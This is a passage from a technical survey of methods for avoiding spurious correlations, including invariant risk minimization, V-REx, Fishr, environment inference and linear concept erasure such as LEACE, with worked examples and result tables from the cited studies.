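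On Colored MNIST, V-REx scored 68.7% in the test environment with the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for IRMv1, which is hardly different from IRMv1's 66.9% given the variation between runs. The difference was larger when Krueger and colleagues also changed how common the classes, certain digits or certain shades were in each environment, and V-REx did better in every case. To rule out a bad choice of settings, they tried 340 random combinations for each degree of imbalance. When the imbalance was strong, IRMv1 never did better than chance, and V-REx did so in only 2.0% to 23.7% of trials, depending on the kind of imbalance.

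V-REx can fail when some environments are noisier than others. In the worked example, the correct predictor X1 has an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and V-REx penalizes the difference. The only linear predictor with equal errors in both environments is X2, with an error of 1 in each, so a large λ would make V-REx select the spurious variable. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal losses can identify the causes of Y, but they assume that Y is equally predictable for all inputs. They report that V-REx performs poorly on simulated data with unequal noise, where IRM performs better.

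This matters for real data because one hospital may have worse scanners than another, and even a model that uses the right features of the scans will make more errors there.

### Fishr: equal gradient variances

Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, compare gradients instead of losses. The gradient for a single example shows how that example would change each weight of the network. Let gₑⁱ be the gradient for example i in environment e, ḡₑ the average over the nₑ examples there, and

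vₑ = Σᵢ (gₑⁱ − ḡₑ)² / (nₑ − 1),

where the squares apply to each weight separately. The vector vₑ measures how much the examples in environment e disagree about each weight. Fishr adds to the average loss the penalty

λ · (1/m) Σₑ ‖vₑ − v̄‖²,

where v̄ is the mean of the vectors vₑ. If a network relies on colour, the environment with more exceptions to the colour rule has more examples that pull against the rest, so its gradient variance is different.

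Equal gradient variances also bring the losses closer together. For the constant term in the last layer, the gradient is the prediction minus the label, so its square is the squared error. This part of the penalty therefore compares mean squared errors much as V-REx compares losses, and Fishr probably shares V-REx's difficulty with unequal noise as a result. The gradient variance also approximates the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the loss rises when a weight moves away from its trained value. Ramé and colleagues argue that when the curvature is similar across environments, a change of weights is less likely to be harmless in one environment and damaging in another.

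They compared the methods on Colored MNIST under one set of settings, again the ones chosen for IRMv1, and also tested each network on greyscale digits:

| Method | Made equal across environments | Training | Test, colour reversed | Test, greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRMv1 | Best scaling of the predictions | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | Average loss | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
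| Fishr | Gradient variance | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |

Fishr did best with reversed colours. The greyscale column shows that the ERM network had learned to recognize the digits at least as well as the others. Much of its failure came from the weight it gave to the spurious feature, as with the Waterbirds network that recognized birds on a grey background.

Ramé and colleagues then ran Fishr on DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets for testing such methods. When they chose settings using data from the test environment, Fishr's average accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 68.7% for ERM and 66.9% for IRM. Colored MNIST accounts for three quarters of Fishr's lead over ERM. On the other six datasets, Fishr averaged 71.1% and ERM averaged 70.5%.

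### Three kinds of shortcut in text

Colored MNIST has only one kind of spurious feature, a colour that depends on the label. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested whether IRMv1 also works when the correlation arises in other ways. They froze DistilBERT, a small language model that turns a text into 768 numbers, and trained only one linear layer on top. ERM and IRMv1 therefore adjusted the same weights and differed only in their objective.

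They gave three text datasets a shortcut, a spurious feature that is easy to use. The tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics a news article belongs to, and whether a film description is of a thriller or a romance. The shortcut arose in one of three ways:

- **The label produces the feature.** They inserted a word that depends on the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". It agreed with the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment and 90% in the other. They also changed 20% of the training labels at random so that the text itself would be a less reliable guide.
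- **A hidden factor affects both.** A randomly drawn class pulled some of the labels towards itself and also determined the inserted word. The word misreported this class 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection links the two.** They inserted nothing but chose which texts to include. In the training data for film descriptions, for example, most romances were long and most thrillers short. Such typical texts made up 70% of one environment and 90% of the other.

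In each case the test data reversed the shortcut completely. The table's last column shows how much accuracy IRMv1 lost on new texts from the training environments.

| Shortcut | Dataset | ERM, reversed | IRMv1, reversed | Cost of IRMv1 in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by the label | Book reviews | 11.7% | 67.2% | 5.6 points |
| | News | 41.7% | 79.8% | 4.1 |
| | Films | 14.7% | 72.8% | 2.2 |
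| Hidden factor | Book reviews | 50.1% | 63.8% | 3.6 |
| | News | 24.4% | 69.9% | 11.7 |
| | Films | 62.2% | 69.1% | 2.2 |
| Selection | Book reviews | 54.4% | 72.1% | 5.5 |
| | News | 75.6% | 83.6% | 4.5 |
| | Films | 20.9% | 70.1% | 7.8 |

IRMv1 did better than ERM in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but its ordinary accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower. The gain depended more on how badly ERM failed than on how the shortcut arose. IRMv1 scored between 64% and 84% in every case, while ERM ranged from 12% to 76%.

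The results for the hidden factor are less certain than the others. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 after searching over four values. In that search, ERM was more accurate than every version of IRMv1 in all twelve conditions with a hidden factor, yet they describe IRMv1 as consistently better in the search. They do not reconcile the two sets of results, which may come from shortcuts of different strength.

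The search also chose λ by accuracy on the reversed data, as in the work on Colored MNIST. Choosing λ this way probably explains little of the gains in the first group. With 20% label noise on the book reviews, ERM scored 11.2% in the search, and IRMv1 scored between 63.5% and 67.8% for all four values of λ.

Grunenwald and colleagues then varied the difference between the training environments while keeping the average strength of the shortcut fixed. When the environments do not differ, IRMv1 has no variation to detect and offers no advantage over ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRMv1 to start discarding the shortcut, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. This is encouraging because environments may differ only slightly in practice.

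They also varied the share of wrong training labels. On book reviews with an inserted word, ERM's accuracy under reversal fell from 41.2% with no wrong labels to 6.1% with 25% wrong, while IRMv1's stayed at about 67%. More label noise makes the shortcut the better predictor in training, so ERM relies on it more, but it does not make the shortcut more stable across environments.

### Biographies and actors' names

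Two further tests used shortcuts with more meaning than an inserted "moon". The first used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies in which gender is associated with profession. Grunenwald and colleagues made ten pairs of professions, each with one mostly male and one mostly female, such as physician and nurse. They selected biographies so that the person's gender was the typical one for the profession in 99% of one training environment, 80% of the other, and none of the test data. The model received no gender label, but it could infer gender from names and pronouns.

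Average accuracy on the reversed data rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRMv1, and accuracy rose for every pair. The gains were larger for professions with similar biographies (43.9 points on average) than for dissimilar ones (26.9 points). ERM relies more on gender when the biographies contain less information about the profession. But for attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRMv1 raised accuracy only from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still no better than guessing. For disc jockeys and paralegals, the gain was only 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 13.2.

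In the second test, the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. About 5% of the training reviews had an actor's name inserted, Morgan Freeman to indicate a positive review and Adam Sandler to indicate a negative one. The name matched the label every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. Grunenwald and colleagues tested each model on unchanged reviews, reviews with a matching name, and reviews with a misleading name.

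| Test reviews | ERM | IRMv1, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Misleading name | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three together | 73.9% | 70.4% |

IRMv1 was far less sensitive to the names but less accurate overall. With λ = 10, its overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly above ERM's, but a misleading name still lowered its accuracy by 14.6 points on average, compared with 18.6 for ERM.

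The average loss of 4.9 points at λ = 100 also combines opposite effects in the two classes. A misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points but raised it on positive reviews by 5.1. For positive reviews, the model had begun to treat Sandler's name as a sign of praise. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT may already have different associations with the two actors, so a single λ cannot suppress both at the same rate.

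The best weight varied widely between tasks. They used 100 for the inserted words and 1,000 for the biographies, while 10 gave the best overall accuracy with the actors' names. The training data doesn't show which weight to use, because lower training accuracy could mean that the model has stopped using either a shortcut or something useful.

### Constructed environments and frozen features

Grunenwald and colleagues knew what the shortcut was and built environments in which its strength differed. Two real websites or hospitals may have the same spurious correlation to the same degree, or they may differ in ways that also affect the core features. Earlier work on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, suggests that the choice of environments matters. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, Dranker and colleagues found in 2021 that IRM brought limited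 benefits when the environments were existing genres of text, but did better when they built the environments around a known bias.

The experiments also kept the classes balanced in every environment, which avoids a problem IRM has when the label causes the text. Suppose the word "heart" appears in 80% of descriptions of romances and 20% of those of thrillers in every environment. If half the films in an environment are romances, 80% of the descriptions containing the word are of romances. If four fifths are romances, the figure is 94%. IRM would penalize this good feature because the expected label given the word differs between the two environments, even though the word is used in the same way. Matching features within each class would keep the feature.

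Finally, because the encoder was frozen, IRMv1 only reweighted features that DistilBERT already had, which is much easier than learning invariant features from pixels or words. A network with many trainable weights may be able to bring the penalty close to zero on the training data while still relying on the shortcut.

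## When invariant risk minimization recovers the right features

Whether IRM finds the core features depends on the number of environments, how they differ and how flexible the representation is. Several groups have derived conditions for success in models simple enough to analyse mathematically. The original Colored MNIST meets most of these conditions, but real photographs and text may not.

### Counting environments

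Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which each example has a label y of +1 or −1, some core features z_c and some spurious features z_e. In environment e,

z_c = y·μ_c + noise of variance σ_c²
z_e = y·μ_e + noise of variance σ_e²

The noise is normally distributed and independent for each feature. The core features behave the same way in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e vary. The network receives an input x = f(z_c, z_e), where f mixes the features without losing information. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective, not chance. The ideal predictor uses all the core features and none of the spurious ones.

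If f and the representation are linear, the ideal predictor is the best solution to the IRM problem only when there are more environments than spurious features. With fewer environments, a linear representation can combine unstable features into one that looks stable. Take a weighted sum v·z_e. Its best weight in environment e is

2(v·μ_e) / (‖v‖²σ_e²).

The sum satisfies IRM's constraint if this weight is the same in every training environment, which holds if v·μ_e = σ_e² for each environment. This gives one linear equation per environment and one unknown per spurious feature, so a solution generally exists as long as there are no more environments than spurious features.

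Suppose two spurious features have noise of variance 1, and their means for positive examples are (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in the other. Each feature's mean changes between environments, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both. In a new environment with means (−2, −1), the sum predicts the wrong label. A third training environment with means (1, 1) would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because its mean there is 2.

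IRM's objective is lower with such a sum than without it, because adding the sum to the core features lowers the training loss. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor using only spurious features can make fewer training errors than the ideal predictor. If the core features have ‖μ_c‖/σ_c = 1 and the classes are balanced, the ideal predictor is wrong 15.9% of the time. The sum in the example is wrong 1.7% of the time in training and 98.3% in the reversed environment.

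Colored MNIST has two training environments and one spurious feature, so it has enough environments by this count. A collection of photographs may have hundreds of incidental features but come from only a few places, so it may not have enough.

### Nonlinear representations

With a nonlinear representation, having more environments than spurious features no longer guarantees that IRM recovers the right features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves differently near the training data and far from it. In the space of spurious features, they draw a ball around the mean of each class in each training environment. Φ outputs only the core features inside the balls but also outputs the spurious features outside them, where the classifier uses them as ERM would.

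Almost all the training data lies inside the balls. With 100 spurious features, noise of variance 1 and balls of radius √200, the paper's bound implies that fewer than four in a million training examples fall outside. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, so it is practically zero. On the few examples outside, the predictor matches ERM's loss, which is lower than the ideal predictor's, so it may achieve a lower IRMv1 objective than the ideal predictor.

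In a new environment far from all the training ones, nearly every example falls outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious features there point strongly enough to the opposite label, the predictor's error rate is about 97.5% or higher. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to V-REx and similar methods.

The proof shows that such a predictor exists but not that training would find it, and gradient descent may rarely learn a switch of this kind. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize where the training data lies. In Colored MNIST, the test images have the same two colours as the training images, so they don't fall outside the region the training data covers. The result matters more for a hospital whose scans look unlike any in the training set.

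Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, obtain guarantees for nonlinear representations by assuming more about the data. They fit a model of how hidden features generate the input, then work out which of those features cause the label. They prove that this method recovers the hidden features up to simple transformations if the features generate the input in the same way in every environment and their distribution, given the label and environment, belongs to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution. Either assumption would be hard to check for photographs.

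### A counterexample with two bits

IRMv1 can fail even when the environments overlap completely and outnumber the spurious features. In the two-bit model, Kamath and colleagues let the digit disagree with the label 10% of the time. Colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other, so the digit is the better predictor in both.

The failure comes from a difference between the full IRM principle and the linear version that IRMv1 approximates. Full IRM allows the classifier to be any function of Φ(x), while the linear version only checks whether multiplying Φ(x) by a number would lower the loss. Let a be the prediction when both bits are +1, and b the prediction when the digit is +1 and the colour −1, with opposite predictions for the opposite bits. Under squared loss, an environment where colour disagrees with probability β passes the linear check if

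a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in β, so a predictor that passes at two values of β passes at all of them. There are four solutions. One predicts zero for every image (a = b = 0) and one uses only the digit (a = b = 0.8). The other two use colour, one with a = 0.956 and b = 0.294 and the other with these values swapped. The linear version selects the solution with a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, which has a total training loss of 0.32, compared with 0.36 for the digit-only solution.

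| Method | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Test loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear version | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear version of IRM relies on colour more than ERM does, and it accepts this predictor because two errors cancel. When the digit and colour bits agree, the average label in their direction is 0.95 in one environment and 0.93 in the other, so a prediction of 0.956 is slightly too high. When they disagree, the average label in the digit's direction is 0.38 and 0.50 in the same two environments, so a prediction of 0.294 is too low. No single multiplier can correct both errors. Full IRM can adjust each prediction separately. The best adjustments differ between the environments, so it rejects the representation.

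Raising λ makes the problem worse because it moves IRMv1 from the ERM solution to the linear one. Adding environments helps only if they raise the average β to about 0.29. Less label noise can make IRMv1 less reliable, because the two extra solutions exist only when the digit and the label disagree less than about 14.6% of the time. These solutions do not arise in the original Colored MNIST, where the two disagree 25% of the time.

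Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on Colored MNIST with the new probabilities. IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM, but the two had about the same test loss, whereas the calculation predicts that IRMv1 does worse. Its disadvantage became clearer with a network that processed the greyscale image and the colour separately.

In problems like this one, where the inputs take finitely many values, full IRM can identify the invariant predictors from almost any two environments, provided the distribution changes smoothly enough between them. There are only finitely many ways to group the inputs, whereas the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues has continuous weights to tune. However, full IRM is not a practical training method, and it can still select the worse of two invariant features. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which it selects the feature with the lower training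 loss, but this feature is uninformative more often in later environments. The increase in loss is small in their example, at most 0.50 compared with 0.47.

Sampling error can also make invariant risk minimization fail. With a digit error of 0.25 and colour errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three environments, the linear version correctly selects the digit. When Kamath and colleagues changed these probabilities by at most 0.005, it predicted zero for every image, because no useful predictor satisfied all three constraints exactly. Errors of this size are typical with about 7,500 images per environment. IRMv1 allows small violations at moderate values of λ, but a very large λ probably also leads it to predict zero for every image, so the right λ depends on the amount of data.

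### When the core feature determines the label

In Colored MNIST, colour carries information about the label that the digit lacks, because some labels are flipped. In most collections of animal photographs, people assign the label by looking at the animal, so the background adds no information about the label once the animal is known. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRM may have no advantage over ERM in such classification problems.

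Suppose a core bit always equals the label and a spurious bit usually does. A linear classifier that puts some weight on the spurious bit but more on the core bit still makes no errors in any environment, so it is optimal in all of them and satisfies IRM's constraint. Adding environments does not help, because the classifier has no errors that could vary between them.

The extra weight causes errors only if the spurious feature later takes values that were absent from training. With weights of 1 and 0.5 and a threshold of 0.75, the classifier is right for every combination of zeros and ones. But if the spurious feature rises to 3, as it might with an unusually green pasture, the total is at least 1.5 and the classifier always predicts the positive label. Ahuja and colleagues prove that success depends on which values appear in later environments:

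| Later environments | ERM and IRM | With an information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Only combinations of features seen in training | Succeed | Succeeds |
| New values of the spurious features only | Fail | Succeeds |
| New values of the core features | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The last row applies when a gap separates the core features of the two classes. Many boundaries fit in the gap, and the training data don't determine which one is right for a later example that falls there. The first row assumes unlimited data. Waterbirds, for example, includes all four combinations of bird and background but has too few mismatched pictures for ERM to succeed on new ones.

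An information bottleneck makes the representation keep only as much information about the input as it needs to predict the label. If the core bit and the spurious bit agree 90% of the time, a representation that keeps both has an entropy of 1.47 bits. The core bit alone has an entropy of 1 bit and still predicts every label. Ahuja and colleagues add the bottleneck to the IRMv1 objective as a third term, κ·Var(Φ), which penalizes the variance of the output with weight κ. Variance can replace entropy in the penalty because it sets an upper limit on entropy. The bottleneck cannot always replace the invariance penalty. If the core feature consists of two bits and a single spurious bit predicts the label better in training, the bottleneck favours the spurious bit.

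The bottleneck also speeds up training. In the example with one core and one spurious bit, gradient descent under ERM eventually removes the spurious weight, but very slowly. When the bottleneck has reduced the spurious weight to 0.1% of the core weight, it is still at least 9% under ERM.

Ahuja and colleagues compared the penalties on two versions of Colored MNIST, the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, and a test built from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday objects:

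| Dataset | ERM | Bottleneck only | IRMv1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, with label noise | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Colored MNIST, no label noise | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Camera traps | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The combination did as well as the better single penalty on both versions of Colored MNIST, as the theory predicts. On the photographs, the bottleneck alone did best, and adding the invariance penalty lowered accuracy. In a simulated version of the cow and camel problem, the combination made no errors with three environments but had a 43% error rate with six. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help, but tuning without test data is also a problem for IRMv1.

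### How different the environments must be

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, calculate how much data IRM-like methods need when environments differ only slightly. They assume normally distributed data with d dimensions, of which k are core and d − k are spurious. Their separation parameter γ measures how much the spurious features vary between environments. For each spurious feature j, let Δⱼ be the difference between its highest and lowest average across environments, among examples with the same core features. Then

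γ² = E[ maxⱼ Δⱼ² ].

Consider the case where environments differ only in how strongly the label affects each spurious feature. If these strengths are the same everywhere, γ is zero and no amount of data identifies the core features. Otherwise, with m environments, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to

k(d − k) / (mγ²).

Every method has a substantial worst-case error with less than half the critical number. Once there are more than twice that number, the best method's error falls steadily as data is added. Halving γ quadruples the data needed, because a difference of size γ must be distinguishable from sampling error, which shrinks only as the inverse square root of the sample size.

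The formula also requires the environments to differ by a similar amount in every spurious direction, because γ reflects only the feature that varies most. γ could be large because colour differs greatly between environments, even if the background hardly changes. Meeting this requirement takes at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same number.

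Even with enough data and variation, finding the core features may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues consider a family of problems in which a hidden combination of a few variables predicts the label. Exhaustive search can find the combination from a moderate amount of data, but they assume that no fast algorithm can. They then add one spurious variable whose link with the label varies across environments. A fast method for finding the core feature in these environments would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption.

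Known hard problems motivate the assumption, but it is not derived from them. The difficulty also comes from finding the hidden combination, which would be just as hard without a spurious variable. The result is therefore more a limit on finding predictive features in general than on telling core features from spurious ones. Fast methods work under extra conditions, for example when the spurious features' correlations with the label vary but the core features' correlations stay stable.

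In simulations with 20 features, four of them core, exhaustive search reached the same accuracy as the best fast method with up to 27 times fewer samples. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of selected features that were core from 20%, which is what random selection would give, to 100%. Zhou and colleagues also measured worst-group accuracy on image datasets, including CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and gender is the spurious feature:

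| Dataset | ERM, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | ERM, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54% | 61% | 76% | 84% |
| CelebA | 76% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 74% | 84% | 86% |

These results support the theory less strongly than the simulations do. On Colored MNIST, IRM beat ERM by 7 points even at γ = 0, where the environments should not help. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the high-diversity setting also removed the shared spurious correlation, which explains why ERM improved so much and left little room for IRM to do better.

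Zhou and colleagues suggest checking how diverse the training environments are before attributing a failure to the training method. One can train a network by ERM and measure how much the correlation between each of its features and the label varies across environments. If the variation is small, data from new environments is likely to help more than additional data from the same ones.

### Inferring the environments

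Many datasets have no environment labels, or have labels that do not reflect the spurious feature. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method, EIIL, that creates environments from the mistakes of an ordinary model:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the training examples between two environments so as to make the IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
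3. Train a new model on these environments with an invariant learning method.

If the reference model uses only colour, the most revealing split puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the exceptions in the other. In the two-bit model, this gives β = 0 and β = 1, which are much further apart than 0.1 and 0.2. On Colored MNIST, EIIL followed by IRMv1 scored 68.4% in the test environment, compared with 65.5% for IRMv1 with the original environments. The standard deviations were over two points, so the improvement is uncertain, but EIIL did not need environment labels.

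The method can also use a constant correlation, provided it has exceptions to put in the second environment. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues combined the inferred environments with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true group labels. In recognizing toxic online comments, it rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. However, they chose the settings for that test using worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires some group labels.

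EIIL depends on the reference model having learned the wrong feature. When Creager and colleagues reduced the label noise in Colored MNIST below 10%, ERM relied on the digit and did well, while EIIL failed. EIIL had split the images by whether the digit matched the label, so the digit looked unstable and invariant learning discarded it. EIIL worked at every noise level when they programmed the reference model to use only colour. On Waterbirds, a partly trained reference model worked better than a fully trained one, probably because networks learn the background early.

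The pooled data alone cannot replace this assumption. In the two-bit model, the data show how often each bit is right, but not which bit the designer cares about. Other methods make different assumptions. *HRM*, described in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023), clusters the examples and alternates between learning an invariant predictor and improving the clusters.

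### Two criteria for inferred groups

Splitting examples by whether the reference model gets them right can hide a second shortcut. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) assume that the core and spurious features are independent among examples with the same label, and propose two criteria that inferred groups must meet.

The falsity exposure criterion requires the groups to reveal every spurious correlation. A property of the spurious features can have the same relationship with the label in every group only if it is unrelated to the label. Suppose each digit has a colour and a small patch that both predict its label, but colour predicts it better. The reference model follows colour when the two disagree, so EIIL separates the images by whether colour matches the label. The patch matches the label equally often in both groups,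 so it looks like a core feature and the new model uses it.

The label balance criterion requires the same class proportions in every group. Otherwise, IRM can penalize a good feature, as with the word "heart" when the share of romances varied between groups. The groups that EIIL produced on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing language inference, did not meet this criterion, since their label ratios were 2.87 and 0.17.

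Chen and colleagues designed a method, SCILL, to meet both criteria. It groups examples for which the reference model makes similar predictions, and keeps splitting each group until those predictions carry no detectable information about the label within it. If the reference model captures all the spurious features, those features then provide no further information about the label within any group. SCILL also weights the examples so that every group has the same class proportions.

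They tested it on digits with a colour and a patch, and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs where a common shortcut in MNLI fails. The shortcut is to assume that one sentence follows from another if they share many words. All EIIL and SCILL results in the table use the IRMv1 penalty.

| Test | Data used to choose settings | ERM | EIIL | SCILL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and patch | Like the training data | 50.6% | 50.6% | 62.5% |
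| Colour and patch | Like the test data | 54.5% | 63.6% | 67.5% |
| HANS | Like the training data | 64.9% | 65.4% | 69.1% |
| HANS | Like the test data | 64.9% | 66.4% | 68.7% |

SCILL's advantage on the digits was largest when the researchers chose settings without data from the test distribution, which is the more realistic case. In that case, removing the weights lowered its accuracy from 62.5% to 51.0%, so the new groups alone were not enough. For the language task, the reference model used hand-crafted features of sentence structure, so someone had to know what kind of shortcut to look for.

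## Removing a spurious feature by linear projection

A network that fails on mismatched pictures may still represent the core feature well, as Kirichenko and colleagues found on Waterbirds. It may then be enough to edit the finished representation so that the classifier can no longer recover the spurious feature from it. Linear projection finds the directions that predict the spurious feature and sets each example's component along them to zero. It does not require retraining the network, unlike a penalty applied while features are learned. It doesn't need environments either, but someone has to mark the value of the spurious feature on a set of examples. Below, h is the representation Φ(x), Y is the label, and Z is the spurious feature, also called the attribute.

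### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, remove one direction at a time:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from h, and let w be its weight vector.
2. Remove the component along w from every example: h ← h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.
3. Repeat with a new classifier until none does better than guessing the most common value of Z.

The method is named after the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of vectors that the classifier maps to zero. If Z has two values, each round removes one dimension. One round is usually not enough because several directions can each carry part of the information about Z.

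Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. At first, a linear classifier perfectly separated the 7,500 words most associated with men from the 7,500 most associated with women. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%.

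### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a formula that does the job in one step. They define linear guardedness as the state in which no linear classifier can predict Z from h with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This has to hold for every convex loss, a class that includes squared error and cross-entropy. They prove that it is equivalent to a simple condition on averages:

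E[h | Z = z] = E[h] for every value z.

This means that the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute or, equivalently, that every component of h has zero covariance with Z.

Equal averages are enough because the loss is convex and the classifier is linear. Among examples with the same value of Z, the average loss is at least the loss of the average prediction, which is the classifier's prediction at the average h. If the average h is the same for every value of Z, the classifier can do no better than giving every example the same output.

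A linear map P therefore guards Z whenever PΣ_hz = 0, where Σ_hz is the covariance between h and Z. Many maps meet this condition. LEACE is the one that changes the representation least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − E[h]).

W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_hz, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula centres and whitens h, isolates the part that varies with the attribute, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from h.

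If Z has two values and the covariance matrix Σ of h is invertible, the formula becomes

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − E[h])] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the two attribute means. The first bracket is proportional to the least-squares prediction of Z. LEACE therefore moves each example along the line joining the two means, by an amount that depends on how strongly the example resembles one group or the other.

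LEACE removes only one dimension for a two-valued attribute. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase information about 18 part-of-speech tags (such as noun and verb) from the language model BERT, it removed 17 dimensions. Iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing.

They also removed gender from BERT's representations of the biographies in Bias in Bios. The existing profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Its bias, measured as the typical difference between men and women in how often it recognized their profession, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the classifier to the edited representations raised the bias to 0.158. Linear guardedness therefore does not stop a classifier from treating men and women in the same profession differently.

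### What nonlinear classifiers can still recover

Two groups can have equal averages and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one coordinate of h is 0 whenever Z = −1, and +1 or −1 with equal probability whenever Z = +1. Its average is 0 in both groups, so a linear classifier learns nothing from it, but its square determines Z.

After the projection had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to chance on the word embeddings, a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Another kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so one classifier's failure to recover an attribute is weak evidence that the attribute is gone.

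He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same gap in images. They applied LEACE to representations of CelebA faces from four pretrained networks, using 85 pairs of a label and an attribute. They used AUROC to measure how well classifiers could recover the attribute. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the attribute scores higher than a random example without it, so chance is 0.5. On new images, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the pretrained network, and small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

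Nonlinear recovery of the attribute matters less when the projection comes just before the final layer, because the classifier there is linear. After an earlier projection, the remaining layers can recover the attribute nonlinearly. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each projection to the output of the layers they have already edited. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised the loss of the language model LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. They conjecture that no practical method can hide an attribute from all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

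### A worked example

The condition for linear guardedness does not mention the label, which causes trouble when label and attribute go together. Let Y and Z each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let their correlation be ρ, so that they agree on a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the examples. The representation has one coordinate for each:

h = (Y, Z) + noise of equal variance in both coordinates.

A designer who wants to remove the spurious feature would delete the second coordinate. But most examples with Z = +1 also have Y = +1, so the average of h is (ρ, 1) for Z = +1 and (−ρ, −1) for Z = −1. The difference of means therefore points along (ρ, 1) instead of (0, 1). Projecting it out leaves only the direction (1, −ρ), along which an example has the value

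(Y − ρZ)/√(1 + ρ²) + noise.

The average of this value over examples with Y = +1 measures how much of the label signal is left. It equals (1 − ρ²)/√(1 + ρ²).

| ρ | Examples where Y and Z agree | Label signal | For Y = +1, Z = +1 | For Y = +1, Z = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | no examples |

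The remaining direction still depends on the spurious feature, but with the opposite sign. This makes the label hard to predict when it agrees with the spurious feature and easy to predict when it disagrees.

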